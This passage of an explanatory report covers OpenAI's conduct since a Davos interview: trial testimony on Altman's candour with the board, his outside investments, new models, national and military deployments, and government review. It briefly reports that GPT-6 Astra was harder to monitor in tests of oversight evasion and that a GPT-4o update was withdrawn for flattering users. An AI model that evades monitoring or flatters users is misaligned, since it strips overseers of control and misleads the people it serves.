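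The memo looked less reliable under questioning. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever had not spoken to several of the people involved. Doing so "didn't occur to me", he said. In one section, he accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether a new version of GPT-4 had to go before an internal safety board. He admitted that he did not know whether the model had gone before the board or whether Altman had opposed sending it there. He said the experience had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

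Murati later provided some of that firsthand knowledge in recorded testimony played at the trial in May 2026. She said she was concerned that Altman told one person one thing and another person the opposite. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports that she also described him as deceptive at times. But she had wanted him to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, because she thought the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Her name at the top of the letter demanding his return therefore did not show that she had found him honest.

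Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, supported part of Toner's account. She said the board had "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI released ChatGPT without communicating with it. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him, so she is hardly a neutral witness, but Toner, who has no such tie, agrees with her on this point. Toner testified by video that the directors had no single reason for firing Altman. She described a pattern of behaviour involving his "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

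According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, Altman said, "I was not trying to deceive the board," attributed the conflict partly to "misunderstandings", and criticised how the board had handled his removal. Some of what Sutskever called lying could have been misunderstanding. Sutskever said Altman once told him and a colleague conflicting things about how the company would be run, which might have been deceit or a manager's habit of telling everyone what they wanted to hear. Either would be a problem for a board that depends on its chief executive for information.

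The witnesses had their own interests. Murati and Sutskever both now run AI start-ups, but Sutskever also held a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), and he believed OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. He had strong financial reasons to protect the company, yet he confirmed that the memo's main charge was his view at the time.

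In his testimony, Sutskever also explained why the firing happened when it did. He had been considering it for at least a year but had not thought it feasible until the majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after a rapid series of departures. The empty seats gave Sutskever the opportunity, so Altman's lesson about letting problems fester applied to his own case, perhaps more than he knew. Sutskever agreed that the directors were inexperienced and said this was why they had rushed the process. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

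Sutskever also disclosed that, the weekend after the firing, the remaining directors discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff. Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever did not know which side had approached the other first. He opposed the idea and remembered the other directors as "a lot more supportive". The talks ended almost immediately because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

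### Growth versus guardrails

Little of this testimony directly matches Axios's summary of the firing, "growth vs. guardrails". Toner spoke of honesty and oversight, WilmerHale's lawyers ruled out product safety and the pace of development as reasons for it, and the parts of Sutskever's memo read out at his deposition mostly concern how Altman treated his colleagues. No witness identified a product that the directors wanted to stop and Altman insisted on releasing.

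Still, a board can enforce guardrails only if executives are candid with it. Directors who learn of ChatGPT from social media cannot delay its release, and they cannot enforce safety checks if they are given wrong answers about them. Sutskever told the court that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI. He also recalled executives warning the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and Toner replying that this could be consistent with the company's mission. Few directors of an ordinary business would say that, and it makes sense only if they put the mission's safety above the company's survival.

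Axios was therefore right about what some of the directors thought was at stake, but its phrase makes the firing sound like a disagreement over policy. The better-supported explanation is that they no longer believed what Altman told them. By the trial, Axios had moved closer to this view. Its *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) said the fight was over whether either man could be trusted to put AI safety ahead of money and control.

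### Altman's outside investments

Altman had told Fried that his outside projects supported OpenAI. A document shown at the trial confirms that many of his investments were connected to the company, which is what worried his critics. At the end of 2025, his stakes in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI were worth more than $2 billion in total, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). The largest were $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, which is trying to build a fusion power plant, $633 million in the payments company Stripe, and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on ageing. He owned no direct stake in OpenAI, although Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reported that he had an indirect one through Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he used to run.

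Helion best illustrates both sides of the argument. Altman first invested in the company in 2015, years before ChatGPT made electricity an urgent problem for OpenAI. In 2024 the two companies signed an agreement that allowed OpenAI to buy power in the future. Altman said he was "recused from it on both sides" and did not sign. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reported that OpenAI had not yet bought any power from Helion, and that Altman left Helion's board in March 2026 as the companies explored a larger deal.

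But when Musk's lawyer asked what recusal meant in practice, Altman said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". That leaves out the earlier stages of proposing a deal and arguing for it. Altman testified that in late 2022 he had asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and had vouched for it as a good deal. He also acknowledged spending "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI securing energy and computing power, which he did while chairing Helion's board.

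Altman's conflict of interest was clearer with Reddit. OpenAI agreed a content deal with the company in May 2024, and Altman, who had recently held Reddit shares worth more than $600 million, took part in the negotiations. In his defence, he said that the deal had grown out of mediation under threat of legal action, that the board had asked him to take part because he knew the most about it, and that other people were in the room. The board was to approve any final terms, an arrangement he called "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal". Directors can legitimately approve such a deal if they know about the conflict and judge the terms for themselves, which again depends on how fully the chief executive informs them.

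The investments also drew attention outside the courtroom. On 8 May 2026 the House Oversight Committee asked Altman for documents on how OpenAI handled conflicts of interest, and mentioned Helion in its request. Days later, ten Republican state attorneys general urged the US Securities and Exchange Commission to examine the matter before OpenAI sold shares to the public.

On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted their advisory verdict and dismissed his claims, AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. The jury did not rule on the merits, as Goldman (2026) noted in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, so the trial left open whether Altman had been honest and whether his deals were proper. Altman kept his job and his seat on the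 board. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

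## After the interview: stronger models, national versions of ChatGPT and work for governments

### GPT-5 and its successors

GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, almost nineteen months after Altman told Fried that launching it was his top priority. OpenAI released many other models first. Its *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) lists five that GPT-5 replaced in ChatGPT: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5, o3 and o4-mini. The last two are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. GPT-5 combined a reasoning model with a faster one and used a router, a program that estimates how hard a question is, to choose between them.

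As Altman had predicted, the new model could do "a lot, lot more" than the models of January 2024. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5 scored 94.6% on a hard American school mathematics competition and solved 74.9% of a standard set of real programming problems. With web search, its answers were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error. In an internal OpenAI test of professional work across more than 40 occupations, GPT-5 did as well as experts or better in roughly half the cases.

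But users had already received much of this improvement gradually. Someone who moved from o3 to GPT-5 saw a smaller change than someone who had last used GPT-4. That fits Altman's comparison with the iPhone better than his suggestion at Bloomberg House that each new model might be as big a leap as GPT-4 had been.

GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that it came from OpenAI's largest training run, on more than 100,000 graphics processors in Texas, and that other AI models had a significant role in supervising the training. In Davos, Altman had given the everyday example of a computer that could summarise the day's most important emails. In OpenAI's demonstration, Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while searching for food and booking a tennis court.

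As of December 2026, OpenAI's newest frontier model is GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends it for users' "hardest projects". On Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional tasks, it beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points and cost less than a third as much to run, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). OpenAI also reported that it scored 5.5 points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, but noted that Fable's published results leave out nine tasks on which a fallback model was used. OpenAI made this comparison itself, on a single test, so it does not establish which company has the better model.

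Altman told Fried that the most important thing about AI was "just that it gets smarter". By 2026 OpenAI had delayed the release of one model, Astra, for more safety tests because it might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected computer systems without step-by-step human help. The company also acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models in tests of whether it could evade oversight. Shortly before the release, Altman told Axios that from then on OpenAI would be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety".

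Altman's statements about AGI also became bolder. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off* cites a New York Times report that he told Donald Trump the industry would deliver AGI during Trump's term. In September 2026 Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. Altman was more cautious, saying that a model able to invent things that matter would be "very AGI-like".

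### Scientific discovery

Altman had told Fried that AI would "help vastly accelerate the rate of scientific discovery", though not in 2024. The clearest evidence so far comes from mathematics. When OpenAI released Astra, it reported an improved result on the gaps between prime numbers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems.

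On 8 September, OpenAI published a far bigger result, a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move, and mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow always stays smooth. OpenAI's computer-checked proof shows that it does not, because the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours.

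A count of many solved problems is better evidence of acceleration than a single famous proof, which could be a fluke. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder, a writer on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months. The earlier record for a whole year was four. AI companies have the most reason to try much-discussed problems first, so the count doesn't measure how much faster ordinary mathematical work has become.

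Mathematics suits AI unusually well. A computer can check a proof line by line, so thousands of agents can try ideas at once and quickly discard the failures. In drug development, AI may supply better ideas and read the results faster, but biologists still have to make each compound, test it on cells and animals, and wait just as long for patients to respond.

OpenAI's own evidence from outside mathematics is weaker. Astra set new records in biology, chemistry, medicine and physics, but on evaluations with questions already written. GPT-6.2 Astra went further on the Vals Science Index, in which a model must interpret real biological data and run experiments to find out how a simulated system works. This is closer to research than an exam is, but someone designed the simulated system and knows the answer. OpenAI says it believes the model is the best in the world for scientists. That may well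 be true, and scientists may already be working faster because of it, but test scores don't measure how much faster. Altman's forecast has held up for the best-known problems in mathematics, but a similar acceleration has not yet been shown in the laboratory sciences.

### Customization for users

Altman had expected answers to vary mostly with each user's values. With GPT-5, OpenAI moved slightly in that direction by adding four optional personalities (Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd), which changed ChatGPT's manner rather than its opinions.

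OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) divides the instructions in the Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave, into hard rules and defaults. Nobody outside OpenAI can switch off the hard rules, but users and developers can change defaults such as tone, level of detail and point of view. Truthfulness and objectivity are also defaults, but a model should depart from them only when someone explicitly tells it to. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without first asking the user to justify the business. This is close to what Altman meant when he said a toolmaker had to be "somewhat uncomfortable" with some uses.

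A model that adapts to its user can also end up flattering them. In 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o because it made the model excessively agreeable. The update was not a customization feature and the flattery was accidental, but it showed how easily a model can go from respecting a user's values to telling them what they want to hear. In tests designed to provoke flattery, the share of flattering replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6% with GPT-5.

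### A ChatGPT for the Emirates

OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries in May 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). Through the programme, it helps governments build data centres and promises their citizens a customized ChatGPT, "localized in their language and for their culture". OpenAI hoped to start with ten projects. The United Arab Emirates was an early partner, and OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes plans for a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi and Emirati investment in American data centres.

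Albergotti (2026) reported on 6 February, in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, that OpenAI was working with the Emirati AI company G42 on a ChatGPT tuned for the UAE. It would use the local dialect of Arabic and might restrict some content. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow the monarchy's political line. OpenAI officials said the version was for the country's government, and that ordinary users in the UAE would keep the global ChatGPT, adjusted only where Emirati law bans certain content. OpenAI makes such versions by giving an existing model further training.

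The same day, OpenAI published its rules for localization, the adaptation of a model to a country's language, laws and norms. According to OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), its red-line principles apply to every deployment, including those for governments. They forbid using its models to persecute people, conduct mass surveillance, manipulate people on a large scale or erode their participation in civic life. OpenAI makes further promises for the products it offers directly to consumers. Localization may change the language or tone of an answer, but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, each affected answer must tell the user what kind of information is missing and why. ChatGPT must also mark anything it adds.

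In Davos, Altman had implied a simpler rule, under which OpenAI would not accommodate a country that wanted gay people killed but might accept other views that he rejected and another culture held. Suppose a country bans the promotion of gay rights, a hypothetical case that Albergotti also uses, and someone there asks ChatGPT about gay rights. Altman's rule would probably let OpenAI comply with the ban, since censorship falls well short of killing. The 2026 rules may also let the consumer version comply, but it must tell the user that something has been removed because of the law, and it may not present the government's view as the one best supported by the evidence. The written rules for consumers are therefore stricter than the one Altman improvised.

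OpenAI's promises on facts and omissions in the consumer ChatGPT don't cover versions that it does not offer directly to consumers, so they may not protect users of a government version. For example, an Emirati official who asks for a summary of the criticisms of a government policy might receive only the official line, without any notice. In the consumer ChatGPT, this would break the promises. The Model Spec's default of objectivity might still apply to a government version, but a developer can override it with an explicit instruction, and a government that commissions its own chatbot could presumably do the same.

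The remaining limits are the red lines, the Model Spec's other hard rules, OpenAI's usage policies and any limits in the contract. A ministry that uses a loyal chatbot to draft speeches is hardly manipulating anyone, since ministries have always employed loyal speechwriters. If it used the same model to answer citizens' questions, the ban on large-scale manipulation might apply, but OpenAI has not explained where manipulation begins. OpenAI for Countries also proposes providing citizens with a customized ChatGPT through deals with their governments, and it is unclear which promises would protect those citizens.

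OpenAI had made a government version before, launching ChatGPT Gov for American agencies in January 2025. According to Arab News' *OpenAI tailors version of ChatGPT for US government* (2025), OpenAI already had some 90,000 users in federal, state and local government. ChatGPT Gov was meant to help agencies meet their security requirements and, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Gov*, is subject to the company's ordinary usage policies. A chatbot that followed a ruling family's politics would be different, and OpenAI has a financial reason to be accommodating. MGX, an investment firm backed by G42, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025, and Altman was seeking another $50 billion when Albergotti wrote.

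OpenAI does not appear to have launched the Emirati version by December 2026. Altman was in Abu Dhabi on 2 November for the signing of four agreements. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes one of them, a project to put government rules into a form AI can read so that models can help officials check permit applications. The others covered investment analysis, the state oil company, and a five-year plan to bring OpenAI's models to Emirati government, businesses and schools. None of the reported terms mentions a ChatGPT with its own political outlook. Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* (2026) noted that the government project so far consisted of one pilot, on food imports, in which officials make the final decisions and can trace each AI assessment to the regulation behind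 it.

In July the Abu Dhabi government made Microsoft 365 Copilot the standard AI tool for its civil servants, with 35,000 licences (Abu Dhabi Government, 2026). This may have weakened the case for a special version of ChatGPT, or G42 and OpenAI may need more time. They could also launch a version for internal government use without announcing it.

Altman called the question of countries "somewhat less important" than users' values. He was right for most ChatGPT users, who can change its manner and point of view themselves, while the national versions OpenAI has disclosed amount to little more than a pilot for students in Estonia. But this was wrong for OpenAI as a company, which now has a programme and a set of rules for countries, and they take up a good deal of Altman's time. Countries also raise the harder problem, because citizens might never learn that a government had chosen their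 chatbot's politics, whereas users who want a cynical chatbot choose it themselves.

But governments may find this kind of control difficult. Albergotti points out that language models are unpredictable, that users can trick them into ignoring restrictions, and that people in countries with strict censorship may turn to open models that run on their own devices.

### Military work

A week before Davos, OpenAI's usage policy still listed "military and warfare" among the forbidden uses. The company deleted those words in January 2024 but still banned using its models to harm others or develop weapons. Altman seems to have reasoned that OpenAI should judge each use instead of excluding a customer altogether. Video Highlight's *Sam Altman Just Revealed NEW DETAILS About GPT-5* presents his answer to Fried this way, but it is an automated and not very reliable summary of a video about the interview.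 The examples OpenAI gave that week were all mild.

OpenAI's military work moved closer to combat within a year. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with Anduril, an American weapons maker, to help US forces detect and respond to hostile drones. OpenAI described this as defensive work to protect soldiers. In June 2025 the Defense Department awarded OpenAI a one-year contract worth up to $200 million for prototypes, some of them for warfighting. OpenAI emphasised health care for service members and cyber defence, and said that every use had to follow its policies.

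In late February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply models for the department's classified networks. It announced the deal within hours of a break between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which had refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI said its agreement ruled out using the models for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or to make high-stakes automated decisions such as social-credit scoring. But the contract allowed any other lawful use, and it barred the models from directing autonomous weapons only where law or department policy required human control. OpenAI told critics that the department would have to follow those laws and policies as they stood at signing, even if they later changed. A few days later Altman conceded that the company had rushed the announcement, and the two sides added clearer language on the surveillance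 of Americans.

Altman told Fried that there were "a lot of things that we have to start slowly on", and for the first year OpenAI more or less did start slowly. It then went from drone defence to classified networks in about fourteen months, and Altman himself has acknowledged that the last step was hasty. In Davos he said that models should not "make kill decisions". The ban on directing autonomous weapons keeps that limit, which is as narrow now as it was then.

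### Early access for the US government

Governments have also begun examining OpenAI's models. Before GPT-5's release, OpenAI and partners, including the American and British government institutes that test AI, spent 5,000 hours red-teaming it, which means deliberately searching for ways to make a model misbehave. In 2026 the Trump administration set up a framework that lets officials examine some advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*. He called the review "a productive process" and said it was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it."

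A company may not feel very free to refuse, since the government is also a large customer and can exclude a supplier. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that the Pentagon affirmed its ban on Anthropic's Mythos model the same day OpenAI released Astra.

Altman told Axios that when he first testified to Congress, in 2023, he had expected it to set basic rules for advanced AI. Congress has not done so, and the White House does not plan to publish the framework that officials use in the meantime. The public can see what OpenAI has promised in its localization rules, but nobody outside the process can see what the government asks of a new model or what would lead officials to object.
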